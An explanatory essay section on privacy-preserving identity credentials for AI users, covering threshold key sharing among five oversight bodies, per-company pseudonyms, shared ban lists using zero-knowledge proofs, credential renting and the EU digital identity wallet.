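
Five independent bodies share the private key that opens the encrypted file, and any three of them can use it together. The five might be a court, a privacy regulator, a police watchdog, a bar association and a university.

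To see how this works, suppose the key is 42. The system hides it in a curve whose other two numbers are random:

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

Each body gets the height of the curve at one point. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the heights are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Three points determine a curve of this kind, but infinitely many such curves pass through any two. The first three bodies can therefore recover the key:

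3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so nobody can learn anything about the key from two shares. The bodies can also create their shares together, so nobody ever holds the whole key.

Suppose police trace an attack on a hospital to account 7f3a at Birch. They get a court order for that account, and Birch gives them the encrypted file. Three of the five bodies check the order, and each applies its share of the key to that one file. Police combine the three results and read the name "Marta Lind". Since the bodies never assemble the full key, every other customer's file stays encrypted.

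| | Her name | Her pseudonyms | Her prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Yes | None | No |
| Birch | No | 7f3a | Those sent to Birch |
| Maple | No | c912 | Those sent to Maple |
| Any one of the five bodies | No | None | No |
| Police after the order | Yes | 7f3a | Only if the order also covers them |

The police know who Marta is, but Maple can't tell them whether she is a customer because it doesn't know its customers' names. American agencies can send a suspect's name to thousands of banks, but that wouldn't work here. The police could seize her phone and, if they could extract *s*, calculate c912 themselves. Otherwise they would have to ask the five bodies to open every file at Maple, which is the kind of search the protocol is supposed to prevent.

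### When the protocol doesn't protect people, or doesn't catch them

Marta could lend or rent her credential to someone else, and the five bodies would then open the wrong person's name. Adler and colleagues worry about "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI programs. They cite an estimate that the underground market in account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. They recommend limiting how many accounts each credential can open and making holders prove from time to time that they still control it. Both measures make renting a credential more expensive but don't prevent it.

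The five bodies could also abuse their power. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 5% chance of being unavailable when police bring a valid order. (These figures are invented.)

| Bodies that must agree | Chance that enough are corrupt to open a file improperly | Chance that too few are available for a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
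| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five bodies to cooperate is a sensible compromise if the bodies are independent. If one government appoints all five heads, or can pass a law ordering them to cooperate, the true risk is much higher. Putting some of the bodies in other countries would help, but a foreign body might refuse a legitimate request.

Adler and colleagues note that a government that issues credentials may also be able to force companies to hand over their records, and that a fully private credential must stay private even then. Any protocol that lets a court uncover a name partly fails that test. For people who trust neither the courts nor the five bodies, a credential with no name in it is safer. Its drawback is that police can get an offender banned but can't learn the offender's identity from the credential.

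A pseudonym also gives little protection in a small group. Suppose only 25 people hold a credential that allows them to test power grids, and account 7f3a connects from Oslo, where just one of them works. The company can guess the name without opening any records. Marta's prompts might also mention her employer, or her browser might be recognisable across several sites. Adler and colleagues warn that their credentials don't prevent such tracking.

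The protocol therefore hides people best in a registry of millions, which is also the hardest kind to justify. Applicants to a small vetted programme usually give the company their names and references anyway, so rules on access and deletion matter more there.

### Can companies share a ban?

Suppose Birch, an AI company, bans Marta for trying to design a pathogen and wants to warn Maple, another AI company. Birch can send her pseudonym, 7f3a, but Maple knows her as c912, so the warning is useless. Using a different pseudonym at each company stops them from combining their records on her, but it also stops them from recognising her as a banned user.

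They could have each person use one pseudonym at every AI company, calculated as H(*s*, AI companies). Maple would then recognise Marta at once, but the two companies could also link the records of every honest customer they share.

Alternatively, Birch could ask a court to order that Marta's name be revealed, and the issuer could cancel her credential. This affects only Marta, but it takes time and turns a company's decision into an official one. It would be reasonable if she had attempted a biological attack, but excessive if she had only sent spam.

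Cryptographers have a third method, which lets companies share a ban without being able to link anyone's accounts. Birch publishes Marta's pseudonym, 7f3a, on a shared ban list. Her phone then has to prove to Maple, again in zero knowledge, that H(*s*, Birch) isn't 7f3a. It can't, because 7f3a is her pseudonym at Birch, but an honest customer's phone can do so without revealing that customer's pseudonym there.

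The drawback is that checks get slower as the list grows, because each phone has to prove it doesn't match any entry. If one comparison took a thousandth of a second, a list of 1,000 people would take a second and a list of a million would take about 17 minutes. To keep the list short, companies would have to reserve it for serious offences, which they should do anyway. If Birch banned Marta by mistake, she would lose access to every company in the scheme, so she would need a quick appeal to somebody outside Birch.

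### What people have built so far

Parts of this already exist, although OpenAI and Anthropic still ask for a photo ID when they verify someone. Two of the 2024 proposal's lead authors worked at OpenAI. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a close real-world counterpart to their idea. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a follow-up study, describes systems from the cryptocurrency world that try to establish that each participant is a different person. Idena makes participants pass a test designed to be hard for machines, and BrightID relies on people vouching for each other, but neither is meant to give police a participant's name.

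Many digital identity systems offer much less privacy. Estonia's national ID card uses cryptography to let citizens sign contracts online, but it isn't designed to hide which citizen is signing.

The European Union's digital identity wallet could give far more people something closer to Marta's credential. The wallet is an app that holds a state-verified identity and lets its owner show only part of it, such as being over 18. EU countries must offer one by the end of 2026. Companies must accept a pseudonym from a wallet user unless the law requires them to identify the person. A law that made AI companies record their users' names would therefore let them refuse pseudonyms.

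Separate uses of the wallet can be linked to the same person unless it is designed to prevent this. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the digital signatures planned for it could act as serial numbers, which companies and issuers could compare. They recommended anonymous credentials instead.

*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes building anonymous tokens on top of the wallet. A website would learn that a real person vouches for a visitor, but not who that person is. Each person would have a fixed number of pseudonyms per site in each period, so a program acting for them couldn't pose as a large number of people. If the pseudonyms changed each period, though, bans would lapse too, so a site that wanted permanent bans would need pseudonyms that stay the same.

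People without a wallet couldn't take part, including many foreigners from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone. According to Adler and colleagues, around 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document. Biometric alternatives exclude others. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) gives the example of iris scans, which don't work for people without irises. It also argues that people can't meaningfully consent to a check if they have no practical way to opt out. These are reasons for a registry of AI users to leave basic access open to people without a credential and require one only for restricted capabilities.

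Wallets would also give governments a new power. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that a state could cancel someone's wallet identity, and the person would get no new tokens once the current period ended. If every AI company relied on those tokens, a government could cut a critic off from all the companies without their cooperation. Adler and colleagues would reduce this risk by having several independent issuers, each giving a person one credential. But someone with credentials from five issuers would have five pseudonyms at Birch, so Birch would have to ban that person five times.
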